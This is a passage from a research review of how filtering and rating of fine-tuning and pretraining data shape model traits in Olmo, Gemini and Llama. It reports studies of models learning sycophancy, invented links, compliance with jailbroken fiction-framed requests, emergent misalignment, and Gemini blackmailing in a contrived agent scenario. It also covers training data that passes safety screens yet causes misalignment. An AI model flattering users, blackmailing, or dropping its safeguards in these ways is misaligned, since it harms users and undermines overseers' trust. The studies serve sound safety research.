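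In a third dataset, HH-Harmless, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, but training on it made Olmo less safe. Many of the chosen responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own. A rater that only picks the better of two responses can't prevent this, but requiring chosen responses to meet a fixed minimum safety rating might.

The study calls its results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive". The method ranks the changes in values without estimating their size, and it failed on some datasets, including Olmo's own supervised fine-tuning data. It also assumes that different values can be compared, both in the test and inside the model. The evidence that data selection can change a model's safety seems firmer than the evidence about separate values. Refusal also seems to be the only behaviour that filtering clearly changed in *Data filtering works a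 lot worse than you would expect*, another study of Olmo's fine-tuning data.

### What Olmo's preference data taught by accident

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a different method, sparse autoencoders, to analyse the same preference dataset, Dolci, which has about 260,000 pairs. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks and sells tools for doing so. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into many features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers recorded which groups of features were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen those groups.

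The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes for patterns across the dataset (R² = 0.9) and 58% for patterns tied to a particular kind of prompt. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for prompts unlike the training data.

The analysis found many pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. Several of these requests are framed as fiction. In one, the user describes an imaginary world without ethics and tells the model to play a rogue AI that must find a drug dealer, and the chosen response plays along. After preference training, models complied with more harmful requests on standard tests, but they also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. Training had made the models less likely to refuse in general, so part of the fall in Olmo's "safe" values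 could reflect an improvement that its developers wanted.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, reports the same loss of safeguards with the preference data for Tülu 3. GPT-4o rated many of those pairs on UltraFeedback's four aspects, which don't include safety. A refusal probably scores badly on instruction following and helpfulness, whether or not the request should be refused. Such scores would be enough to teach a model to comply with harmful requests without anyone intending it, although Goodfire's experiments don't isolate the ratings as the cause.

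Other lessons were odder:

| Kind of prompt | What models did more after preference training |
|---|---|
| Requests for help on sensitive topics | Gave links, nearly all of them invented |
| Profound-sounding or nonsensical physics | Praised the user instead of answering neutrally |
| Questions about a test item | Named the benchmark it came from |
| Fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish | Wrote the scene with enthusiasm |

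The links are an example of a proxy failing. A response with links looks well supported, so a rater that doesn't open them will score it higher.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent these four behaviours during training, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. They had more success with safeguards. The best method subtracted a multiple of a concept's score from the training reward, which fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing needless ones. Filtering was weaker because it can only remove a lesson from the data, not add the opposite one.

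### A filter for one trait that removes several

One of Goodfire's experiments comes close to directly testing whether filters can separate traits. Training on Dolci made a Llama model use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. The researchers targeted one of these at a time, for example by excluding the tokens that a classifier linked to bold text, and then counted all five in the model's output. Simple text searches can count these features, so the researchers didn't use an LLM judge.

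Most methods reduced the other four traits along with the target. A linear classifier trained to detect one kind of formatting acted more like a general detector of elaborate style. Filters built on single features from the sparse autoencoders were more specific but removed less of the targeted trait. This may be because the model represents bold text with several features and each filter caught only some of them. Helpfulness and honesty are probably at least as hard to separate as bold text and emoji, which are more concrete.

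### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Goodfire found almost no general increase in sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a large increase using a different test. They asked Olmo factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with 11 user objections of varying force. Olmo switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. Goodfire used other benchmarks and mostly a Llama model, so the results can both be right, but they suggest that "sycophancy" covers more than one thing.

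Dolci contains almost nothing that resembles this behaviour. Only 4% of its examples have more than one turn, and the researchers searched these and found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. None of the 11 chosen responses gives in to a false objection.

The likely source is the models that wrote the responses. In about half of Dolci, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response, with no rater. The large model is 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in to an objection. In most of the rest of Dolci, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from a pool written by 23 models.

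| Preference data used to train Olmo | Answers abandoned under pressure |
|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 12% |
| All of Dolci | 32% |
| Large model chosen, tiny model rejected | 35% |
| The same pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

Training on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Blank and colleagues suggest that sycophancy still rose because larger models write better responses, which a judge will tend to choose, and also tend to be more sycophantic. In 15 further experiments with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate.

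A quality rating can therefore select for a trait of the writer that no single response displays. Rating each example for sycophancy would not help much, because individual examples don't show it, and removing up to 60,000 of the pairs most closely associated with the behaviour had only a weak effect. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, which is closer to how most quality filters are used, produced less than half the increase that preference training did.

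## Removing unwanted traits with LLM raters: experiments on Olmo and Gemini

Blank and colleagues traced Olmo 3's sycophancy to preference training. Removing an unwanted trait looks simpler in supervised fine-tuning, where a developer can drop the examples that a rater scores highest for that trait. This works only if the rater measures the trait and the model doesn't learn it from the remaining examples. In experiments on Olmo 3 and Gemini, models often kept a trait after researchers removed the examples that seemed to teach it.

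### Seven behaviours in a small Olmo 3 run

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for Olmo's reasoning version. They started from a version of the model that had finished pretraining and "mid-training", a further 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. To save computation, they trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model.

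They picked seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

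Each behaviour had 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers against a rubric. Four kinds of rater then scored every training example for its likely contribution to each behaviour.

| Rater | Basis of an example's score |
|---|---|
| LLM judge | Gemini 3 Flash's rating of the text, from −5 to 5 |
| Probe | A linear classifier on the model's activations, trained on synthetic responses with and without the behaviour |
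| Activation comparison | How closely fine-tuning's effect on the activations for this example matches its effect on questions that bring out the behaviour |
| EK-FAC | An estimate, from gradients, of the example's influence on the answers to such questions |

For each rater and behaviour, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples, retrained from the same starting point and compared the result with removing 10% at random. They then repeated this with 25%. Removing the top-rated examples clearly affected refusal. For the other behaviours, removing the top 10% generally did no better than random removal, and removing 25% had little more effect. The apparent exception, on the probe for ethical frameworks, came from a training run that had gone badly, and that model resembled the one before fine-tuning on every behaviour.

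The most striking case is telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, use "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The 10% filter removes 2,500 examples, so any rater that recognised the phrase could easily have caught all 50. Yet the retrained models validated users' feelings as often as before.

For the both-sides behaviour, the researchers also removed increasing amounts of data in the order of the LLM judge's scores. The behaviour declined, but removing data at random reduced it just as quickly.

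These results are good evidence against a large effect of filtering, but the tests could miss a modest one. If a behaviour appears in about half of 100 answers from each model, the rates for two models must differ by roughly 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The small run also produced a poor assistant. In a separate check of whether an answer was usable and in role, 49% of its answers scored above zero, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. A model that can't follow the conversation can't present both sides of a question or redirect a user, so all seven behaviour scores partly measure how well the model acts as an assistant. Removing any data could therefore lower all seven scores at once.

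### What the LLM judge was looking for

The LLM judge's prompt may have made the behaviours harder to tell apart. It included instructions to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influence through compliance with flawed premises, deference, hedging and tone. Only the rubric changed between behaviours, so a response that accepts a false premise could score high for "validates feelings" even if the example doesn't involve feelings. As with the safety prompt for LLM-jp-4, the instructions would cause some overlap between the scores.

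Under the same prompt, most ordinary coding answers should score 0, so a judge following it would miss any effect those answers have on a model's behaviour. But the other three raters didn't use this prompt and did no better on most behaviours, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

### A check with known bad data

Rosser and Lee tested whether the raters worked at all by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice causes broad misbehaviour, called emergent misalignment. Each rater chose 6,000 examples to remove, and GPT-4o judged 800 answers from each retrained model.

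| Chosen by | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Chance | 50% | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 68% | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 163 | 0% |
| The true labels | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The LLM judge did as well as the true labels, using almost the same prompt as in the main experiment. A rater that targets one trait can therefore remove that trait when a recognisable set of examples causes it.

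But the check was much easier than the main task. Half of the data was bad, the bad half was all on one subject, and the researchers removed exactly as many examples as they had added. The trait also didn't appear without the bad examples, whereas Olmo may have had many of the seven behaviours before fine-tuning began.

The table also shows that removing more bad examples doesn't always reduce misalignment more. EK-FAC removed more of them than the activation comparison did, but the model trained on the remaining data gave twice as many misaligned answers. Perhaps the activation comparison found the more harmful examples, or perhaps the two training runs differed by chance.

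### Training on code or reasoning alone

Rosser and Lee also trained models on only the coding problems or only the reasoning and science problems. Six of the seven behaviours still became more common, although bold text and the validation of feelings rose less than with the full data. Refusal did not increase. When they combined the coding data with the quarter of the full dataset that scored highest for refusal, the model began to refuse.

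Coding problems contain few political opinions and little comfort for upset users, so the model probably didn't learn those behaviours by copying examples. Two further checks suggest that many of the behaviours were present before fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Olmo often wandered off the question, and only 14.5% of its answers scored above zero for usability. In one check, the researchers started its reasoning with "Okay, ", as many of its own reasoning traces start. In the other, they counted only its usable answers. Both checks brought its behaviour overall closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviours they closed the gap entirely. A gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the same three that had been weaker after training on code.

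In the other check, they cut off fine-tuned Olmo's responses just before a behaviour appeared and had both versions continue. The results suggest that both versions shared most of the behaviours, but that fine-tuning had taught Olmo to refuse and to validate feelings.

Mid-training is a likely source of the rest. Its data already included the Tülu 3 collection, which Ai2 reused in Olmo's fine-tuning data, and filtering the fine-tuning data can't undo what the model learned in mid-training. Several readers of the study raised this point, and one said the boundary between the two stages is blurring.

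Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some tests on a version of Olmo without mid-training. After four times as much fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for the validation of feelings, and training on code alone reproduced less of the full model's behaviour, so mid-training seems to explain part of the failure. But models with lower behaviour scores in these runs were often generally worse assistants, so some of the improvement from filtering may not be specific to the trait.

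Validating feelings doesn't fit the pattern neatly. The model apparently learned it during fine-tuning, and few examples express it openly, yet filtering failed to remove it in the main experiment.

### A poor rater or a spread-out trait

A filter can fail because the rater picks the wrong examples, or because no small set of examples is responsible. Suppose each example has some influence on a trait. Let v be the standard deviation of that influence divided by its mean, and let ρ be the correlation between the rater's scores and the true influence. If both are normally distributed, removing the top 10% removes this share of the total influence:

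0.10 + 0.1755 × ρ × v

Random removal removes 10%. With a good rater (ρ = 0.9) and very uneven influence (v = 2), the filter removes 42%. With a bad rater (ρ = 0.1) and the same uneven influence, it removes 13.5%. With a perfect rater, it also removes only 13.5% if influence is nearly even across the examples (v = 0.2). The retrained models could look the same in the last two cases, although a better rater would help only in the case with the bad rater.

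Other experiments can separate the cases. The known bad data show that the LLM judge isn't useless, and the coding runs show that examples without any visible sign of a trait can bring it out. Blank and colleagues provide a sharper comparison for sycophancy, using one method to select the preference pairs that should make a model most sycophantic. When a large and a tiny Qwen model had written the pairs, training on the selected ones produced hardly more sycophancy than training on a random subset. On an older collection of preference data, the same method produced more sycophantic models. Since the method can work, its failure on the Qwen pairs suggests that those pairs all carry the trait to a similar degree.

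The tests of bold text are less clear. Rosser and Lee deleted the bold symbols from the training examples, but the model's answers used bold as often as before. Deleting symbols doesn't require a rater, so this seems to rule out poor measurement as the cause. However, a reader who tried a quick replication with Claude's help reported that removing bold from the right examples did reduce bold in the answers, and objected that the original test had changed only the coding data. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the study, perhaps because the questions were different. If the higher figure is right, fine-tuning accounts for much less of the bold text.

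### Replacing responses in Gemini's training

Researchers at Google DeepMind found the same problem in Gemini. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, they gave pretrained versions of two Gemini models only supervised fine-tuning. On a range of safety tests, these models behaved much like the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning data therefore seemed a good place to remove unwanted behaviour. One reader objected that Google's later safety training might be weak, and another asked how much of the effect came from pretraining. The researchers warned against applying the result to other model families.

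When filtering the fine-tuning data then worked badly, Google DeepMind (June 2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, looked for the reason using three traits:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The test asks for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail is measured in a contrived scenario that gives the model, working as an agent, an opportunity to blackmail someone.
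- Negative emotion is distress when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.

LLM raters scored all three. Gemini 3 Flash showed these traits after its normal fine-tuning, and Olmo 3 did not.

The researchers used the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data throughout and varied which models wrote the responses. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on Olmo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and separately on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

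Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's responses but not with Olmo's. A student model's scores broadly followed those of the model that wrote the responses it was trained on. Negative emotion, however, fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model wrote the responses.

The researchers then grouped prompts by the content of their responses. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses (Gemini's or Olmo's) mentioned a date, and in 540 at least one involved role-play. For each group, the researchers either swapped the responses or dropped the prompts, and left the rest of the data unchanged.

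| Change to the prompts that mention dates | Other responses | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Use Olmo's responses | Gemini's | Disappears |
| Drop the prompts | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |
| Use Gemini's responses | Olmo's | Appears |
| Drop the prompts | Olmo's | Almost unchanged |

Role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. So deleting the 5% to 7% of prompts most closely tied to a trait would have done almost nothing to remove it, even though having another model answer those prompts was enough to control it.

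Dropping a prompt leaves the model to generalise from its other data, while replacing the response shows it what to do instead. For example, an ordinary summary of a 2026 document is evidence that the assistant accepts the date. The last row of the table suggests that without any such evidence, the model follows the general tendency of the other responses and does not simply fall back on its pretraining.

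### Which explanations the swaps weaken

The Google DeepMind team had listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails. Its experiments bear on them unevenly.

| Possible reason | Result of the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild forms of the trait escape the rater | Still possible |
| Responses carry hidden signals that only a model with the same initial weights can learn | Weakened, because the writer and the student had different initial weights |
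| Pretraining created a "Gemini" persona, and fine-tuning evokes it | Weakened in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The model infers a persona from the fine-tuning data | Still possible |
| The prompts don't settle how to behave in the test | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the response | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
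| Pretraining fixes the trait | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail, because new responses removed them |

The blackmail result is harder to interpret than the one for dates. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that models trained on its responses pick up this tendency. But almost every swap the team tried affected blackmail. Even using Gemini's responses on 89 prompts about sensitive requests, less than 1% of the data, raised it. Role-play may therefore be one of many causes. Olmo is also a weak comparison, because it almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail and so may have lacked the ability more than the inclination.

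Date confusion may not be very specific to Gemini either. A reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and found only slightly more date confusion than in a Qwen model. This result weakens an explanation based on Gemini's particular character, but it doesn't affect the comparison between dropping and replacing.

### Bundled traits and the assistant persona

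Many of the researchers involved favour an explanation based on personas. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training on an example makes the model more like whatever character would plausibly have written it. If characters who write tidy, patient coding answers also tend to present both sides of political questions, training on those answers will teach the model to present both sides too.

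A calculation shows why dropping and replacing data could then have such different effects. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with persona A or persona B, and each of 1,000 training examples is 1% more likely to come from A than from B.

| Training data | Odds |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 examples | 21,000 to 1 for A |
| 75 examples dropped | 9,900 to 1 for A |
| 75 examples replaced by ones 1.2 times as likely to come from B | 87 to 1 for B |

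Each example reveals little about the persona, so a rater looking for A's traits might find nothing to flag. Deleting a few examples has little effect because the rest point to the same persona. A small number of clearer examples pointing in the other direction can outweigh them all.

When Google DeepMind randomly replaced Olmo's responses with Gemini's, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. If a model had only two personas, a gradual change in the mix should instead cause a sudden switch from one to the other. The persona account fits this result only if a model can adopt a persona to varying degrees.

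Experiments in other settings support parts of it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant took on some of the characters' traits. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found several "misaligned persona" features in a model's activations. One of them, a toxic persona, most strongly controlled whether narrow fine-tuning led to broad misbehaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's alignment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that an assistant inherits its values from fragments of many speakers in the pretraining data, possibly including values its developers never intended.

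If traits do come in bundles, good raters are not enough to remove one trait on its own. Even if two raters measured flattery and political lean perfectly and their scores were uncorrelated, filtering the data on one trait could fail to remove it from the model or could change both. The general factor would then be in the model's behaviour instead of the scores.

The bundling can't be complete, though. Swapping the responses that mention dates changed date confusion, while the other swaps affected it no more than their size would predict. Refusal also varied separately from the other behaviours in the Olmo runs. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona selection model is.

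The main alternative is that a filter leaves mild forms of the trait behind. A comment on Rosser and Lee's study compared it with an experiment in which a model still picked up a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, after researchers had removed every example that seemed to favour it. The commenter suspected that cues to the persona are scattered through the text in ways nobody can interpret. One of the study's authors thought an expert on Catholicism could probably see a slight bias in every document. If so, a more sensitive rater could measure the trait, but a filter would have to discard nearly everything. Rewriting the responses, or having another model write them, would be more practical.

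### Where filtering works

Refusal is the clearest exception. Unlike the other behaviours, it hardly occurred in Olmo before fine-tuning, and training on code didn't change that. Refusals are also rare and easy to recognise. Gemini or Olmo refused only 210 of the 10,000 Olmo prompts that Google DeepMind sampled, so a filter that removes the top 10% can catch nearly all of them.

Unfortunately, developers usually want a model to keep refusing harmful requests, and a helpfulness filter could easily remove this behaviour by accident.

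Filtering has also removed unwanted traits. Preference training had made Olmo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ranked the model's 378,000 preference pairs by how much they likely contributed to this change, using a probe, an LLM judge and a gradient-based method, in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
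|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

The probe did better than the LLM judge when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but not when they removed the smallest number they tried. The judge had compared how toxic the two responses in each pair were, which is a rough proxy for whether a pair teaches a model to comply. Many of the pairs the probe ranked highest explicitly rewarded compliance over refusal, so much of the model's tendency to comply came from a small part of the data.

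As with Gemini, swapping the labels in the pairs worked better than deleting the pairs, although it slightly lowered the trained model's math score. Removing the responses written by four models worked best and didn't require judging individual examples, but it may have removed far more than 30,000 pairs. When a trait comes from the model that wrote a response, that model's name may be more useful than any quality score.

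An LLM rater that recognises obvious cases may not protect a model from unwanted traits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an LLM auditor caught all five known bad cases in a test, but filtering with it did not reduce the transfer of an unsafe habit, and results varied widely between training runs. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

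These failures all concern data used after pretraining, though some readers thought the title of Rosser and Lee's study suggested something broader. Filtering pretraining data differs because it acts before the model has learned the material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models pretrained on filtered tokens later learned to refuse better than an unfiltered model did. Earlier work on toxic text found instead that models that had seen less of it were harder to train to respond well to toxic requests. The effect of a filter on later behaviour therefore seems to depend on what it removes, even in pretraining.

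## What quality filters do to the variety of language and viewpoint

Filtering on a score also shifts unscored traits that correlate with it, such as how formal or technical a text is. The size of the shift depends on how strict the filter is and how strong the correlation is.

### How selection on one score moves other traits

Suppose a score S and an unscored trait T, such as formality, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the pool. The filter keeps every example whose score exceeds a cut-off t. If S is normally distributed and a share p of the pool passes, the average score of the kept examples is

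i = φ(t) / p

where φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. To keep the top 20%, t must be 0.84. The curve's height there is 0.28, so the average score rises by 1.40 standard deviations. The variance of the scores falls from 1 to 1 − k, where k = i(i − t) = 0.78.

Now split the trait into two parts, T = rS + e, where r is its correlation with the score and e is unrelated to the score, with a variance of 1 − r². The filter changes rS and leaves e alone, so after filtering

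mean of T = r × i

variance of T = r²(1 − k) + (1 − r²) = 1 − r²k

The last column of the table shows how many kept examples come from the tenth of the pool that scores lowest on the trait, such as the least formal texts.

| Correlation with the score | Rise in the trait's mean | Variance kept | Kept examples from the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 99% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 93% | 4% |
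| 0.6 | 0.84 | 72% | under 1% |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 37% | almost none |

A summary measure of variety, such as variance, can hide a large loss at one end of a trait's range. When the correlation between the trait and the quality score is 0.3, the filtered data keep 93% of the trait's variance, but the share of texts from the lowest tenth of the range falls from 10% to 4%.

The calculation assumes that the trait rises linearly with the score, with the same scatter at every level, and that the scores are normally distributed. Real scores often take only a few values and bunch near the top. The figures describe the training data, and a model trained on that data may shift by more or less.

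Filtering by quality score can reduce a dialect's share of the data. If 10% of the examples are in a dialect whose scores average half a standard deviation lower than the rest, with the same spread, keeping the top 20% of all examples cuts the dialect's share to about 5%. Keeping only the top 2% cuts it to about 3%.

Distinct criteria can make this side effect worse. Suppose three scores each correlate at 0.3 with formality, and the developer filters on their average. If the scores correlate with each other at 0.9, their average correlates with formality at 0.31, barely more than a single score does. If the scores are independent, their average correlates with formality at 0.52, because averaging cancels their differences and keeps the formality they share.

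### Topic and social background

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for GPT-3 with a simple classifier that distinguished books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and used it to estimate the probability that each of 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers was "high quality".

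Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas had higher average scores, as did larger schools. Each effect is modest, but they add up. In a regression on 968 schools, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point. For a larger contrast, one school might be in a wholly urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. By the published coefficients, its articles would score about 13 points higher than those of a similar school in a wholly rural county, in an area where the figures are 15% and $100,000.

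Together, the school and area measures explained 14% of the variance in the schools' average scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37. The correlation for single articles must be lower, because articles in the same newspaper also differ. Topic mattered more than the school and area measures did. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points.

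The scores also had little to do with several other ideas of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets had nearly the same distribution of scores. The comparison included over 17,000 articles, so even a gap of about two percentage points would have been statistically significant. For essays from an English-language exam, the scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question, and essays about advertising scored much higher than those about group travel. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

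Other pretraining filters also treat social groups differently. *AboutMe* (2024), which analyses websites through their owners' descriptions of themselves, reports that the topics a filter rates highly depend on the texts its developers chose as examples of quality. Because of these topic ratings, the filter keeps more text from some social roles than from others. Classifiers that detect English also missed English pages from regions where English is not the main language, especially in Asia, even after the analysis controlled for length and topic.

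Wettig and colleagues selected 10% of the same collection with each of QuRating's criteria. Selecting by required expertise increased the share of pages about research, law, medicine and software. Selecting by writing style increased the share from artists and writers, while the other three criteria increased the share from people in research roles. This difference in whose text they select is further evidence that the criteria don't all measure the same thing. Overall, QuRating's criteria kept a slightly more even share of pages across groups than the filters in *AboutMe* did.

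These filters all select pretraining text, and most are small classifiers. An LLM rater that follows a rating prompt may score different kinds of text highly, so a developer would need to repeat the analysis on a fine-tuning pool.

### Similarity to a reference set

A classifier like GPT-3's scores a text by how much more likely it is to come from a reference set than from the general pool. As with Meta-rater's domain-similarity scores, a text can therefore score well just by being unlike the pool. In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) examined what such a score measures by training models with 350 million parameters on increasingly filtered data. Accuracy on school science questions generally improved. But when the reference set consisted of GPT-written answers or scientific texts, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted that set worse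 than a model trained on unfiltered data did.

Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, training on it should give better predictions even on the dirtier one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling documents, but not when the classifier had ranked the datasets. Models trained on mid-ranked text even predicted the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5% did, possibly because the mid-ranked text was more varied. They conclude that the classifier's score measures something close to "stylistic or domain similarity".

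A text's length can unintentionally affect such a score. The GPT-written answers were shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier learned to give short texts high scores. Removing the shortest answers from the reference set didn't fix this. The bias disappeared only when the lengths of the ordinary texts matched those of the answers.

Filtering with these classifiers still improved benchmark results, which the paper attributes mainly to the removal of bad text. But a score that helps remove bad text can be a poor guide to differences among good texts, and most of the decisions in strict filtering are between good texts.

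### When filtering goes too far

Researchers noticed early that strict filtering can make models worse. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, used a GPT-3-style classifier to make pretraining sets of 40 gigabytes each. The mildest filter discarded 41% of the documents and the strictest 93%. As filtering became stricter, models with 1.3 billion parameters first improved and then got worse on most of the tasks that showed a clear trend. The sets were all the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain the decline.

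Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. Gao suggests that strict selection on an imperfect proxy picks out texts that merely look good to the classifier. Under the normal model above, that alone would not make performance fall. A weak proxy makes the gains in average true quality small, but they continue to grow as selection gets stricter. If the proxy correlates at 0.3 with true quality, keeping the top 59% of texts raises the average by 0.20 standard deviations, and keeping the top 7% raises it by 0.58.

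At the top of the ranking, either higher scores no longer reflected higher quality, or the data lost variety that the models needed. Another experiment supports the second explanation. The share of text resembling books stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of the documents, then fell sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. Performance on related tasks fell after these declines, though the timing doesn't prove that the declines caused it.

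### Spelling, dialect and LLM raters

LLM raters can also respond to spelling and other surface features. In Hu and colleagues' edit experiments, misspellings lowered GPT-3.5's scores for non-contradiction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four newer LLMs 3,822 responses to questions that invited a stereotype about one of two named people, such as which of them lacked stamina. The LLMs decided whether each response pointed to one of the two people or to neither, before and after the researchers added typos, used informal spelling or removed punctuation.

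With typos in roughly a quarter of the words, Llama-3.1-8B changed 10.7% of its verdicts and Gemma-4-12B changed 1.2%. In the weaker raters, the changes went mostly in one direction. Llama switched from "neither" to one of the people 240 times, about 11% of the responses it had originally judged neutral, and made the opposite switch only twice. GPT-5.4 made the first switch 30 times and the opposite one 24 times, so newer raters may largely avoid the problem.

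Ryu and colleagues also replaced social-media fillers such as "lol" with particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, including "lah", "yaar" and "abi". The raters changed about as many verdicts as they had with the fillers. The researchers conclude that any departure from edited standard English can change a rater's verdict.

This does not establish that LLM raters penalise dialects. The study added particles to artificially misspelled text but kept the grammar standard, whereas real dialects have their own grammar. It also measured judgments about bias rather than quality scores. However, a filter that uses a weak rater to remove biased responses would wrongly remove more neutral text when the spelling is informal. Earlier work that Ryu and colleagues cite found that classifiers flagged African American English, a real dialect, as offensive up to twice as often as other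 text.

### Political content

Raters could also favour some political views, but the available evidence comes from finished datasets. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used LLMs to classify English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their data include several stages of Olmo 3's training:

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
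|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The jump between mid-training and fine-tuning may not be due to quality filters, because the stages differ in much more than filtering. Pretraining data are mostly web pages, while language models wrote many of the responses in the fine-tuning data. Ai2 also filtered the mid-training data more heavily than the pretraining data, but the mid-training data have a slightly lower ratio.

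To raise the ratio of left- to right-leaning texts from 1.77 to 6.28 on its own, a filter would have to score right-leaning texts much lower than left-leaning ones. If it kept the top 20% of texts and scored left-leaning texts the same as the average text, right-leaning texts would have to score about 0.75 standard deviations lower. Comparing one pool before and after filtering would show how much filters contribute, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

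Ceron and colleagues think curation has a limited effect on political content, because pretraining datasets from different developers contain similar positions on eight policy issues. They also found that the positions in training data correlated at 0.88, on average, with those of the models trained on it. Each correlation covers only eight issues, and all the stages of Olmo 3 lean the same way on them, so the figure can't show which stage produced a model's views. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, removing the fine-tuning examples that raters linked to Olmo's liberal lean did little to reduce it.

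### From filtered data to the model's answers

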